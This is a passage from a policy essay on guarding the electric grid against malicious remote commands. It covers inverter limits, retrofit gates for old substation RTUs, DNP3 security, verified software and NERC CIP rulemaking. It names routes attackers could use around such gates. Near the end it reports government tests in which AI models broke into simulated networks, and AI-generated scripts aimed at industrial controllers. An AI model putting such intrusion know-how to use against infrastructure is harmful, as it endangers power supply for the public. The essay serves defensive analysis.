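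A fixed limit that slows the response to every remote order would conflict with the two-second disconnection in IEEE 1547, so the standard would need to change or allow an exception for the utility. A badly chosen limit is also difficult to correct. Germany once required solar installations to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, which seemed harmless while there were few of them. As their number grew, many gigawatts could have disconnected at the same moment, and Germany had to modify about 300,000 installations.

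A limit on power also doesn't protect the device itself. In another of Sandia National Laboratories' scenarios, an intruder falsifies the voltage readings inside a battery, which leads to overcharging and possibly a fire. Preventing this requires a separate limit on the cells, with its own sensor.

| Place for the check | Cost | Coverage | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate in each device | High, with constant communication | New devices, and only while they are connected | Malicious firmware, a hidden radio |
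| Gate on the aggregator's platform | Low per device, since there are few platforms | Devices that take orders only through that platform | The manufacturer's cloud, installer accounts, several platforms at once |
| Fixed local limits | Low in new devices, high if someone has to visit old ones | Commands from every sender, even without a connection | Malicious firmware if the limit isn't in separate hardware, slow attacks on a very large fleet |

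Regulators should probably start with fixed limits in new devices and gates on the largest platforms. The two work well together because the device limits restrain commands that bypass the platform, and the platform's gate can account for line flows that a device can't measure.

Neither can make an inverter keep running. If malicious firmware stops the inverter, a limiter in separate hardware has no power to pass to the grid. Operators therefore also need to know whether the grid would survive losing all the devices that share a manufacturer or a platform. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* develops algorithms for a related problem, sudden changes in demand from compromised appliances. Some choose generator outputs so that no line overloads immediately after any attack up to a given size. Others verify in advance that operators could clear the overloads quickly by adjusting the generators.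 A control room could run such checks without installing anything in customers' homes, but keeping the grid ready for a larger loss would mean paying for more reserves.

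## What can be done with old substation equipment?

Many substations contain relays and RTUs that can't check a signature, let alone a proof. Utilities can wait for this equipment to wear out and then buy replacements with a gate built in. Putting a small checking device in front of the old equipment is quicker, but an intruder may find a route to the breaker that bypasses the device.

### How old is the equipment?

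The United States has about 55,000 substations. In a survey published in 2019, the research company Newton-Evans asked North American utilities how old their relays were. By the respondents' best guesses, an average of 44% had been in service for more than 15 years (61% at Canadian utilities and 25% at American cooperatives), according to T&D World's *A Researcher's Perspective on the North American Protective Relay Marketplace*.

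If 44% of relays are more than 15 years old, utilities installed the other 56% within the last 15 years, or about 3.7% of all relays each year. Some of those went into new substations, so the replacement rate is lower. Even at 3.7% a year, replacing every relay would take 27 years.

Owners often have little reason to replace old equipment quickly. One manufacturer designed a digital relay in the 1990s for 20 years of service and found that it still hadn't reached the end of its useful life after 25. Many relays are older than that and have no software. According to Electric Energy Online, digital models made up 31% to 65% of relays at US utilities in 2006, depending on the type of relay. At one Michigan transmission company, over 80% were still electromechanical (Myrda and Udren, *System-Wide Replacement Strategy for Substation Protection and Automation Systems*, 2006). The electromechanical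 share has probably fallen a lot since then.

An electromechanical relay can't receive a digital command, so a dispatcher's order reaches the breaker through the remote terminal unit (RTU). That makes the RTU the natural place for a retrofit. Good figures for the age of RTUs are hard to find, but Chan and Zhou (2021) write in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* that most SCADA systems in use were installed decades ago. They expect the old systems to take decades more to disappear, because utilities have integrated them so closely with the power equipment.

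### Why do old devices obey any well-formed command?

Early RTUs communicated over analogue telephone lines at 110 to 1,200 bits per second, and their designers worried about noise on the line rather than intruders. Mix (2019), in *RADIANCE*, explains that each message carried an error-detection code, which the receiver recalculated to check for changes caused by noise. This doesn't stop an intruder, who can alter the message and calculate a new code to match. Designers also made RTUs act on any valid command, whoever sent it, so that technicians could test them with portable equipment.

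Three newer protocols inherited this weakness, and standards bodies later added security to each of them.

| Protocol | Origin or main use | Secure version |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Developed in 1979 for industrial controllers | Modbus Security (2018), which uses the same encryption system as secure websites |
| DNP3 | Developed in 1993, the usual SCADA protocol in North America | DNP3 Secure Authentication |
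| IEC 60870-5-104 | SCADA, mostly outside North America | Extensions under the IEC 62351 standard |

Under DNP3 Secure Authentication, an RTU that receives a critical command sends back a challenge and acts only if the control centre answers with a valid authentication code. In a faster mode, the control centre sends the code with the original command.

T&D World's *Research Study* reports that almost all the North American utilities in another Newton-Evans survey used DNP3 for SCADA. Few seem to use the secure version. A 2013 comment to NIST, the US standards agency, noted that many users didn't know the security features existed. *Looking for malicious traffic in electrical SCADA networks* (Santander Pelaez, 2014) reported that a year later the chair of the protocol's technical committee was still pointing out how slowly utilities were adopting the latest version. In February 2026 the US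 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that secure versions of industrial protocols had existed for over two decades without wide adoption, according to MeriTalk.

CISA interviewed operators in energy, water and other industries about why secure protocols have been slow to catch on. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that some said upgrading a component to support secure communication could cost as much as the original. Most found it difficult to manage the digital certificates that identify each device. They also worried that a device might discard a critical safety message because a certificate had expired. Operators may therefore leave an optional check off, as with the firmware signature check in Poland.

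A field trial suggests that these worries are reasonable. Pepco, a utility in the Exelon group, installed DNP3 Secure Authentication on about 100 field devices. Rosborough, Gordon and Waldron (2019) report in *All About Eve* that manufacturers supported incompatible versions, so the utility had to work with them directly to get the devices communicating. On one network of 20 to 40 devices, the extra authentication messages made a weak connection worse. The control centre then repeated its unanswered requests, which overloaded the network and made more devices stop responding.

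### How would a retrofit gate work?

A retrofit gate sits on the cable between the control centre and the RTU. It could handle a command as follows:

1. The control centre sends the command with an authentication code and a certificate.
2. The gate waits for the whole message, then checks the code and the message number.
3. The gate reads the command to find out which breaker it would operate and whether it would open or close it.
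4. It checks the sender's permissions, any interlocks and the certificate.
5. If everything passes, the gate removes the additions and sends the original command to the RTU. Otherwise it drops the command and alerts the control centre.

The RTU needs no modification because it receives the same kind of message as before. The gate can also read the measurements and switch positions that the RTU sends back, so it can apply interlocks. But the gate receives no sign of a relay's trip until the RTU's next report, which may come several seconds later. If an intruder has taken over the RTU, its reports may be false.

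The old lines add more delay than the cryptography does. A serial line typically sends 10 bits for each byte, so a 20-byte command takes 0.17 seconds at 1,200 bits per second. Suppose one box at the control centre adds a 16-byte code and another at the substation checks it. Each box has to receive the whole message before passing it on, so the command takes

0.17 + 0.30 + 0.17 ≈ 0.63 seconds.

Chan and Zhou cite 0.54 seconds as the longest tolerable delay for a SCADA transaction. Adding the code in the control centre's own software would avoid one of the three transmissions and cut the total to about 0.47 seconds. *sSCADA* (2012), a design for plug-in security devices, warns that such delays may trigger time-out errors.

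Certificates about the network are far too large for such a line. A small certificate of 1,000 bytes would take about 8 seconds to send, and the 800-megabyte set of lists for an N-1 check on a large grid would take 77 days. The utility would have to install a faster link or check the proof at the control centre.

Some equipment is even harder to protect. Conitel, an older protocol, groups data into 31-bit words, which standard security products can't process without extra conversion. Some RTUs have a built-in modem, so a separate box would have to convert the analogue signal to digital and back. According to Mix, replacing such equipment is often cheaper than protecting it.

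### Other routes to the same breaker

A gate on one cable can't stop a command that arrives another way. An intruder with access to the cabinet could unplug the cable between the gate and the RTU and connect a laptop to the RTU instead. Rosborough and colleagues call this stretch of cable the "last mile". Exelon had to add alarms and physical protection for the enclosures where it used separate security boxes, but needed fewer such measures where the security was inside the field device.

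Many older RTUs also share a single cable. Chan and Zhou explain that an intruder who takes over one of them can imitate the control centre and send commands to the others. Those commands would not pass through a gate placed where the cable enters the substation. Commands could also bypass the gate through a maintenance modem or the buttons on a relay's front panel.

A gate on the wire from the RTU to the breaker would be harder to bypass. In many older substations, the RTU and the protective relay operate the breaker through separate wires. A contact in the RTU's wire could block an unapproved command to open the breaker, whichever port the command came through, and the relay could still trip the breaker without delay. Newer substations may be harder to retrofit this way because one digital relay often handles both remote commands and trips. Engineers would have to put the gate inside the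 relay or give the two functions separate outputs. In either case, people could still operate the breaker by hand.

Some substations may not need to accept remote commands. These could send measurements to the control room through a data diode, a connection that physically allows information to flow in only one direction, usually because one end of an optical fibre has a transmitter and the other only a receiver. The control room can't send commands back over that connection, so there are no proofs to check, but a crew has to travel to the site whenever a breaker needs operating. That would be reasonable if dispatchers switch equipment there twice a year, but not if they do so every day.

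### What have tests shown?

Exelon has protected thousands of field devices with IPsec, a standard method of encrypting network traffic, using both separate boxes and software inside the devices. Rosborough and colleagues describe it as reliable, though two of the three authors work for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which sells such equipment. Renewing the encryption keys worked well if a message and its reply took less than a second, but a round trip of more than three seconds to one device could block communication with others. IPsec checks only who sent a message and whether anyone changed it.

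Chan and Zhou tested a cheaper arrangement for RTUs that share a cable. One added device monitors all the traffic, and the control centre sends it a copy of each genuine command over a separate secure link. If the device detects a command with no matching copy, it sends the opposite command. One device can cover 30 or more RTUs.

In the laboratory, an ordinary computer stood in for the added device. It had a Wi-Fi link to a simulated control centre and a serial cable carrying 19,200 bits per second. It sent the opposite command an average of 46 milliseconds after a false one. When it reversed a genuine command by mistake, it took 175 milliseconds to send the correction. Both times are well within the 0.54-second limit, but they don't include the time a breaker takes to move.

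Like the system Lin and colleagues built, this device lets a harmful command through and then tries to undo it, so it too risks reconnecting a generator out of step. It also reverses the most serious commands before checking them with the control centre, so an intruder who jammed the wireless link might be able to make it undo the dispatchers' own commands. The device would also have accepted the false commands sent from the dispatchers' workstations in Ukraine in 2015, because the control centre would have sent matching copies.

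The device can also apply local rules that don't depend on the sender. Chan and Zhou's example is remote software updates, which most utilities forbid. In some systems, only the control centre's software enforces that ban, and the RTUs accept an update from anyone connected to the cable. The added device can detect the update and immediately send a command to stop it.

### Can the gate's own software be proved correct?

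A gate with a software flaw would give intruders another computer to attack, so its code should be small and well verified. Many of the necessary parts already exist, but nobody designed them specifically for substations.

The best known is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. It has about 8,700 lines of code, according to *MicroTEE* (2019). Its developers produced a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification, and *HYDRA* (2017) notes that this includes enforcing each program's access rights. A designer could use seL4 to put the software that handles network messages in one compartment and the keys and breaker contact in another. An intruder who exploited a flaw in the network software would still be unable to reach the keys or the breaker contact.

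*MicroTEE* describes seL4 as "proven to be bug-free", which is too strong. The proof assumes that the processor works as described, and the specification could be incomplete. Device drivers run outside the kernel, so they need separate verification. Tegmark and Omohundro say that seL4 took "gargantuan effort" and that their plan would succeed only if AI could do such work quickly and on a large scale.

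The gate also needs a parser, the code that splits an incoming message into its parts. *RecordFlux* (2019) explains that programmers have often mixed this task with acting on the message, which has led to serious security flaws. It instead generates the parser from a formal description of the message format. The method worked on TLS, which secure websites use for encryption, including the part where the Heartbleed flaw occurred. For a substation gate, someone would have to write a similar description of DNP3 and of any older protocol still in use, which may be difficult if the manufacturer never published the details.

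Other work addresses more than the format of a message. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (2024) introduces a language for specifying how industrial devices communicate and uses the F* proof system to prove safety properties of the result. Whether a command is valid can depend on the system's current state, as with an interlock. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) applies verified parsing to permission checks.

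The control centre would also want to check that nobody had replaced the gate's software. *PARseL* (2023) describes a root of trust for seL4. This small protected component can provide a reliable basis for checking the device's other software. Its developers verified that the part that runs during operation works correctly, uses memory safely and doesn't leak secret keys through its timing.

### What happens when the gate fails?

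If a failed gate blocks everything, the control room can't receive measurements from the substation or send commands to it. If a failed gate lets everything through, an intruder can get past it by making it crash. A better design would send measurements around the gate on a one-way connection, so that a failure blocks only commands.

Individual failures should be manageable. If each gate failed once in 100 years on average, 55,000 of them would produce about 550 failures a year across the country, and each would affect one substation until a crew arrived. A mistake that disabled thousands of gates at once, such as a faulty software update, would be much more serious, so utilities should install updates in stages and keep the previous version available.

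Expired certificates are another common cause of lockouts. If every gate needed a new certificate every two years, utilities would renew 27,500 a year, or about 110 each working day. If 1% of renewals went wrong, 275 substations a year could lose remote control. Some operators told CISA they might not enforce expiry dates at first. That would prevent these lockouts, but a stolen key would stay useful for longer.

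Tamper protection that erases keys can also lock out the operator, as Tegmark and Omohundro recognise. They suggest sensors for temperature, electric fields, electromagnetic radiation and acceleration. These are particularly hard to use in substations, because lightning and switching create strong electrical disturbances and a large breaker shakes nearby equipment when it operates. A severe storm might erase the keys just when dispatchers need to restore power. It would be safer for a suspicious reading to raise an alarm first. If the gate does erase its keys, only remote commands should be disabled. The relays, interlocks and synchronism checks should keep working, and a crew should be able to install new keys on site.

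Crews must also be able to operate the breaker without the gate, as they did in Ukraine. An intruder in the substation could do the same, but attackers would need a person at each site, which would make an attack like the one in 2015 much harder.

The bypass should be a physical switch with no network connection. The control room should receive an alarm while the bypass is on, because a crew might otherwise use it during an emergency and forget to turn it off. Rosborough and colleagues warn that staff may bypass complicated security devices out of frustration or lack of training.

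### How much would a rollout cost, and how long would it take?

Substation gates of this kind have no established price, so estimates must rely on comparable equipment. Francis put the average cost of an installed Aurora protection device at about $10,000 in 2011. Bommareddy and colleagues priced a relay at tens of thousands of dollars. Since an upgrade for secure communication can cost as much as the original component, $20,000 is a reasonable low estimate for upgrading a relay. The table also assumes an average of ten breakers per substation and one relay upgrade per breaker.

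| Approach | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One gate in front of the RTU at each substation | 55,000 × $10,000 | $550 million |
| One gate at each breaker | 550,000 × $10,000 | $5.5 billion |
| An upgraded relay at each breaker | 550,000 × $20,000 | $11 billion |

These figures could easily be too low by a factor of two or more. They leave out inflation, faster communication links, the central system that produces the proofs, and the staff who manage keys and updates. Substations with several RTUs would also need more than one gate in the cheapest version.

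Installation could still be much faster than normal replacement. If 200 crews each equipped one substation a week for 50 weeks a year, they would finish all 55,000 in five and a half years. At the usual rate, utilities would install or replace only about a fifth of their relays in that time. Gates at every breaker would take longer to install, because crews have to take equipment out of service to rewire and test it.

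A national electricity industry could afford the $550 million version, but that version is the easiest to get around because it protects only the cable into the RTU. For the same money, utilities could put gates at every breaker in 5,500 substations. That would probably be a better first step if they chose the substations where a false command could do the most damage and used cheaper signature checks at the rest.

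## Could the NERC CIP standards require proof checks?

Utilities and plant owners have been slow to voluntarily adopt even simple checks, such as the Aurora protections and the firmware check in Poland. So proof checks would probably become common only if regulators required them.

In North America, the natural place for a proof requirement is NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The standards process could probably produce one for high-voltage equipment, but at its recent pace utilities wouldn't have to comply until about 2033. It would also leave out most local distribution and nearly all household devices.

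### How does a standard become mandatory?

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC certify one organisation to develop mandatory reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone requests a new or revised standard. If NERC's standards committee accepts the request, a team of industry specialists writes a draft.
2. NERC publishes the draft for comment, usually for 45 days, and holds a ballot. Utilities, power producers, large customers and others vote, and the draft needs two-thirds approval in a count weighted by type of voter.
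3. NERC's board adopts the standard, and NERC files it with FERC.
4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back.
5. After a transition period, auditors examine utilities' evidence. NERC, its six regional bodies or FERC can penalise violations.

Auditors rely mainly on documents. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) explains that utilities need not file anything under that standard but must keep records showing they comply. About 1,673 US organisations must follow the CIP standards.

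Many of those organisations also vote on the text. CIP-014-4, on the physical security of critical substations, received 12% approval in its first ballot in 2024. The drafting team revised it three times before approval reached 79% in May 2026, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). FERC approved it that September, according to its *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026). A proof requirement could easily face as much resistance, since the voters would have to pay for it.

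FERC can order NERC to address a problem by a deadline, but it doesn't write the standard. NERC is trying to speed up drafting. It plans to focus on comments early and use ballots at the end to confirm agreement, and it is exploring an AI tool that would write a first draft. NERC expects to present the rule changes to its board in spring 2027.

### Which equipment do the standards cover?

The CIP standards cover computer systems that support the bulk electric system. By FERC's summary of the definition, that system generally includes transmission equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more and power sources connected at that voltage. It excludes local distribution.

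Utilities sort the covered systems into three categories by how much harm a compromise could do. Systems at large control centres are high impact. The medium-impact category includes control systems at power plants of 1,500 MW or more and at 500-kilovolt substations. The remaining systems, which are the majority, are low impact and have the fewest security requirements.

Low impact systems can still do serious harm together. A 1,000 MW plant would normally be low impact, but losing three at once would exceed the 2.7 GW loss that Texas was prepared for in 2019. In the Polish attack, intruders reached at least 30 small sites on the same day.

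The standards would not cover much of the equipment in the 2015 Ukrainian attack, because the intruders struck distribution companies. In the United States, state commissions regulate local distribution, so requiring a gate at distribution substations nationwide would take action by many states or a new federal law. The standards also don't cover home inverters and chargers.

NERC has started to register "Category 2" plants, which are wind, solar and battery plants that fall below the usual size threshold but have at least 20 megavolt-amperes of capacity and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. *CIP Roadmap* (Georgoulis, 2026) says the grid increasingly depends on these plants and other low impact systems.

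### Do the standards check what a command will do?

Judging by their titles and subjects, the standards mostly concern the security of computers and the people who use them. The table groups the main standards, using the lists in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) and *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025) by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards.

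| Subject | Standards | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CIP-004, CIP-005, CIP-006 | Who can reach a system, over a network or in person |
| Monitoring | CIP-007, CIP-015 | Secure operation of systems and signs of intrusion |
| Change management | CIP-010 | Changes to a system's configuration, and its known weaknesses |
| Suppliers | CIP-013 | Risks in purchased equipment and software |
| Incidents | CIP-008, CIP-009 | Reporting, response and recovery |
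| Information | CIP-011, CIP-012 | Sensitive data, and messages between control centres |

None of these subjects involves calculating how a breaker command would change power flows, so the standards probably don't require checking the consequences of individual commands. Their titles alone can't confirm this, because a title doesn't describe every requirement.

The CIP standards don't seem to generally require even signatures on commands. An updated version of CIP-012 took effect on 1 July 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026). The standard concerns communications between control centres, but a breaker command travels from a control centre to a substation.

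CIP-014 comes closer to a proof requirement because it addresses physical consequences. Transmission owners must study whether losing a substation in a physical attack could cause instability or cascading failures. The new version requires dynamic studies, which follow the grid's behaviour over time, and a written method for judging the results. But owners repeat this assessment only every 36 months, and it covers the loss of a whole substation rather than the effect of a particular command.

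NERC's operating standards, which are separate from the CIP standards, also deal with the grid's physical state. They require transmission operators to assess present and expected conditions at least every 30 minutes. These assessments help operators notice a weak grid, but an attack could happen between them. The Ukrainian intruders struck all three companies within about 30 minutes. A proof requirement would combine the two sets of standards by using the physics in the operating standards to decide whether a control system may carry out a command.

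### Detection without a duty to respond

On 19 March 2026, FERC approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens the rules for low impact systems that outsiders can reach over a network. Order No. 918 describes three additions:

- Utilities must authenticate remote users.
- They must protect passwords and other credentials while these travel over a network.
- They must detect malicious communications to and from these systems, including traffic that doesn't come from a vendor.

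These are sensible responses to what happened in Poland, but they might not have stopped it, because the farms' remote-access devices already required a password. NERC's roadmap recommends requiring multi-factor authentication, which adds a second form of identification, as a later step, so an intruder with a valid password might still get through under CIP-003-11.

Two individuals objected that the standard was incomplete. Tammer Haddad wanted FERC to send it back, arguing that detection without a response lets intruders stay in a network and move to other systems. Michael Ravnitzky wanted FERC to approve it only with additions, including deadlines for responding, minimum requirements for cryptography and separation between parts of a network.

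FERC answered that NERC had reasonably chosen to focus on access and detection. It pointed out that CIP-003-11 already requires utilities to have an incident response plan. It also encouraged NERC to include response times in planned guidance, which utilities don't have to follow.

Haddad and Ravnitzky have a good point. A response plan can help if intruders spend months in a network before acting, as they did in Ukraine, but people can't carry it out quickly enough to stop a command that opens a breaker as soon as it arrives. Since FERC declined to require even a deadline for people to respond, requiring a gate to refuse commands automatically would be a much larger step.

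It would also cost more. FERC estimates that a small utility will spend about $34,000 on CIP-003-11, including three years of paperwork. If all 1,673 organisations spent that much, the total would be $57 million, about a tenth of the cost of the cheapest nationwide retrofit estimated earlier. That retrofit would include distribution substations that the CIP standards don't cover, so the comparison is rough.

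### Exemptions for equipment that can't comply

A proof requirement would need exemptions for the many relays and RTUs that can't check a signature or a proof. FERC has dealt with this problem since 2008, when it allowed "technical feasibility exceptions" so that utilities wouldn't have to replace long-lived equipment early. A utility had to apply for approval, describe its alternative protection and plan how to eventually do without the exception.

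Order No. 919, which FERC issued on the same day as Order No. 918, replaces that system. It mainly covers virtualization, which lets one physical computer run several simulated ones. The 11 revised standards take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). They will allow utilities to run more software on shared hardware. If a gate ran on shared hardware, an intruder who controlled the underlying computer might be able to change the gate's decisions, so a proof requirement would probably have to include separate hardware for the gate.

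The revised standards use the phrase "per system capability" in 15 requirements, six of which previously allowed no exception. If a utility can show that a system is incapable of a required action, it chooses an equally effective alternative and no longer needs approval first. NERC gives the example of a "black box" device whose firmware offers few settings. The Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade group, told FERC that protective relays would increasingly need exceptions as standards demanded more advanced security.

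FERC agreed that exceptions were still necessary, but worried that utilities could grant themselves exceptions with little oversight. It ordered NERC to:

- define when utilities may use an exception, what they must document and what alternative protection they owe;
- require them to report each exception and the reason for it;
- send FERC an annual report with combined, anonymous figures.

These conditions would be a good starting point for old equipment under a proof requirement. The alternative protection could be a retrofit gate or a ban on remote commands at the substation. But FERC's conditions don't include the earlier requirement to plan for ending the exception. Without an end date, a relay from the 1990s could remain exempt for decades, and a utility might have a reason to keep it.

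The inverter standard PRC-029-1 is another precedent. It requires inverter-based plants to stay connected through disturbances but lets owners request exemptions for old hardware. NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2025* (2025) describes an order in which FERC told NERC to clarify what evidence owners must provide and asked for a later assessment of how the exemptions affect reliability. NERC would need a similar assessment of exemptions from a gate requirement, because a few exempt breakers at important substations could affect reliability more than hundreds elsewhere.

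### How long would a proof standard take?

CIP-003-11 is a useful guide because it began with a study of a recognised risk and met little opposition from the industry's trade associations. The dates come from FERC's order, NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) and Folkerth (2026), in *The Lighthouse*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | NERC's board accepts a review of low impact systems |
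| March 2023 | NERC's standards committee accepts a request to draft changes |
| December 2024 | NERC asks FERC to approve the standard |
| September 2025 | FERC proposes to approve it |
| March 2026 | FERC approves it |
| July 2029 | Utilities must comply |

The whole process takes six years and eight months. If NERC's board accepted a comparable study of gates in November 2026, a standard developed at the same pace would take effect in July 2033. Nobody has begun such a study, and proof checking is much less mature than passwords and network monitoring.

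Utilities get almost half of that time to prepare. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2023), an early draft, allows them 36 months to hire and train staff, reconfigure networks, and buy equipment and install it at every affected site, and a faster ballot wouldn't shorten that work.

CIP-015-2 shows the same problem. It extends monitoring inside trusted networks to the systems that control electronic and physical access, such as firewalls and door-control servers. FERC ordered the extension in June 2025. NERC's board adopted the standard on 17 June 2026 and NERC filed it on 1 July, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. FERC approved it on 10 August, less than 14 months after ordering the extension.

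However, the new duties start in October 2029 and don't fully apply until October 2031, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026). Control centres must comply first because a compromise there could affect more of the grid. Substations and power plants have more time because they are spread out and some work may require planned outages. Dragos found adequate monitoring at only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed, though it sells monitoring and its clients may not be typical.

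NERC can draft quickly when it considers a risk urgent. It began work on standards for data centres and other large computing loads in March 2026 and plans to file the first ones by the end of the year. Those standards mostly cover processes such as sharing data and studying new connections. A standard requiring proof checks would also need equipment that manufacturers don't yet sell, so compliance might take a long time even if NERC drafted the standard quickly.

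### What NERC plans to do next

NERC published a roadmap for the CIP standards in January 2026. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, said that grid operations were changing faster than NERC could develop standards, according to the American Public Power Association.

Before writing the roadmap, NERC surveyed people in the industry about 21 risks. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) shows that supply chains ranked first, followed by ransomware and other malware, and then insiders. Old systems ranked seventh, insecure protocols tenth and attacks on aggregators' control systems seventeenth. The ranking is weak evidence of priorities, because NERC received only 88 responses, the scores were close together and 43 responses showed fatigue with the number of risks.

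Buchanan lists five recommendations for the standards:

- require multi-factor authentication for people who connect remotely to low impact systems;
- study encryption and other protection for public communication networks that control centres and other facilities use;
- give higher priority to rules for cloud services;
- examine the risk from inconsistent basic security, especially in low impact systems;
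- decide what minimum security Category 2 plants need.

By July 2026, work on the first three had started, and NERC planned to begin the other two in the third quarter. None of the five involves calculating a command's effect on the grid. The communications study could still help, because a gate needs an authenticated connection for its commands and measurements.

### The European Union's network code

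The EU's network code on cybersecurity, which took effect in 2024, covers risks to electricity flows between countries. Authorities identify "high-impact" and "critical-impact" organisations by estimating how much a cyberattack on each could disrupt those flows. High-impact organisations must apply minimum security controls, and critical-impact organisations must apply advanced ones as well.

The code has no 100-kilovolt threshold, so it can cover distribution companies, aggregators and operators of car chargers if an attack on them could do enough harm. That makes it better suited than NERC's standards to large fleets of small devices. Like those standards, however, it is generally designed to manage organisations' security risks rather than to approve individual commands. European authorities could add proof checks to the advanced controls, but they would have the same problems writing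 the specification and maintaining the model.

### What would a proof requirement have to contain?

The requirement would first have to define the commands it covers. A ban on "harmful commands" would be far vaguer than ordinary security rules, whose terms already cause disputes. For example, in comments published by NERC (2024), the utility FirstEnergy opposed a draft of CIP-003-11 partly because the draft introduced concepts without defining them.

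NERC could begin with remote commands to open or close breakers at the substations that owners identify as critical under CIP-014. Relay trips and operation by hand would be exempt. Before each command, the rule might require an approved checker to confirm, from measurements less than ten seconds old, that no line would exceed its emergency rating and no more than a stated number of customers would lose supply. NERC could add commands to change relay settings next, because they leave more time for the proof.

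FERC describes the newest CIP standards as "objective-based", meaning that they set a goal and let utilities choose how to meet it. Such a standard might require utilities to prevent remote commands that would cause a cascade, without mentioning proofs. A utility could then comply with a fast power flow calculation like the one Lin and colleagues tested. That would be an easier first step, and NERC could require machine-checkable certificates later if the calculations turned out to be unreliable.

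The requirement would also need an approved model of the grid, and CIP-014 shows how hard it is to agree on one. NERC found that owners carried out the risk assessments it requires inconsistently. Some commenters on the new version wanted it to specify a three-phase fault, generally the most severe kind, but the drafting team let owners choose the fault type if they justify their choice. A gate would need an exact rule because it couldn't assess a written justification as an auditor can.

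One utility's command can overload a neighbour's line, so the grid model should probably belong to the regional coordinator rather than to each utility. After each command, operators could compare the model's predicted flows with the measured ones. If the two differed by more than, say, 5%, they would have to investigate and correct the model. Without a test like this, a utility could pass every audit with valid proofs based on an inaccurate model.

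Someone would have to certify the proof checkers. The United States already certifies cryptographic products. Accredited laboratories test them against a federal standard called FIPS 140, and NIST and its Canadian partner issue the certificates. A similar scheme for proof checkers would have to approve security updates quickly, or utilities would be left to choose between a certified checker with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate.

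Proofs would make some of the auditors' work easier. If an operator sent 1,000 gated commands a day for three years and kept every certificate, an auditor could recheck all 1.1 million certificates. At one second each, this would take about 13 days on one computer. The auditor would still need to examine the model, the measurements and any commands that bypassed the gate. The records would also need strong protection, since an intruder could use them to learn when the grid had been weak.

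Exemptions for old equipment wouldn't cover a temporary failure, such as a lost connection or a proof that doesn't arrive in time. Some security duties already don't apply during what NERC defines as "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", which include natural disasters and imminent equipment failures. A proof requirement could use that definition to let operators override a gate, with a time limit and a record of each command.

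Penalties would also need careful design. Operators who risked a fine whenever they overrode a gate might hesitate during a fast-moving cascade, but staff might use overrides routinely if there were no consequences. NERC could protect reasonable emergency decisions from penalties and treat leaving a gate switched off for months as a serious violation.

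## What would a proof add to simpler protections?

If a proof standard can't take effect until about 2033, utilities will have to rely on simpler protections until then, and some of those may turn out to be enough. Whether they are depends on how fast AI systems are improving at attacking control systems and on which harmful commands the simpler protections would miss.

### AI attacks on simulated networks

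The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Getting from reconnaissance to full control takes 32 steps, or an estimated 20 hours for a person. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview became the first to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16, according to DIGIT.

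Another simulation, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment of the kind that runs power plants. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but The Decoder reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial equipment. The failure therefore shows little about how the model would have handled that equipment.

TokenFeed's *An AI Just Passed Every Cyberattack Test Britain Could Design* reports that a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates the results to an AISI update of 13 May but treats the figures as unconfirmed. Both are minor sites.

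The April simulations had no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't tell from the results whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system. But it also found that models kept making progress when they ran for longer, so a well-funded attacker might do better than these tests suggest.

After the April tests, AISI advised installing security updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping logs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Updates are the hardest of these for a utility. Fixing a known flaw in a substation can take months or years, according to POWER magazine, because the work may require a planned outage and help from the manufacturer. Mythos Preview, meanwhile, found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in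 OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

### The August 2026 warning about industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run machinery such as pumps and turbines. The scripts were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, according to the agencies' *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). NSA's press release (2026) listed electricity generation and distribution among the targets.

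The agencies described reconnaissance and preparation but reported no resulting damage. They believed the attackers were learning how particular controllers worked in order to disrupt them later. They also said AI had dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write such scripts, but they gave no measurements.

They recommended mostly basic measures: keeping controllers off the internet, installing updates, requiring multi-factor authentication for remote access, and turning on the controllers' write protection. They also suggested one-way gateways for sending records to other networks. These measures address the weaknesses the attackers were looking for, such as outdated software and default passwords, and none involves calculating what a command would do.

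The Center for AI Safety's *AI is Assisting Cyberattacks* cites news that Iranian hackers broke into a British power plant and caused it to shut down for four days in July.

### A $100 billion blackout

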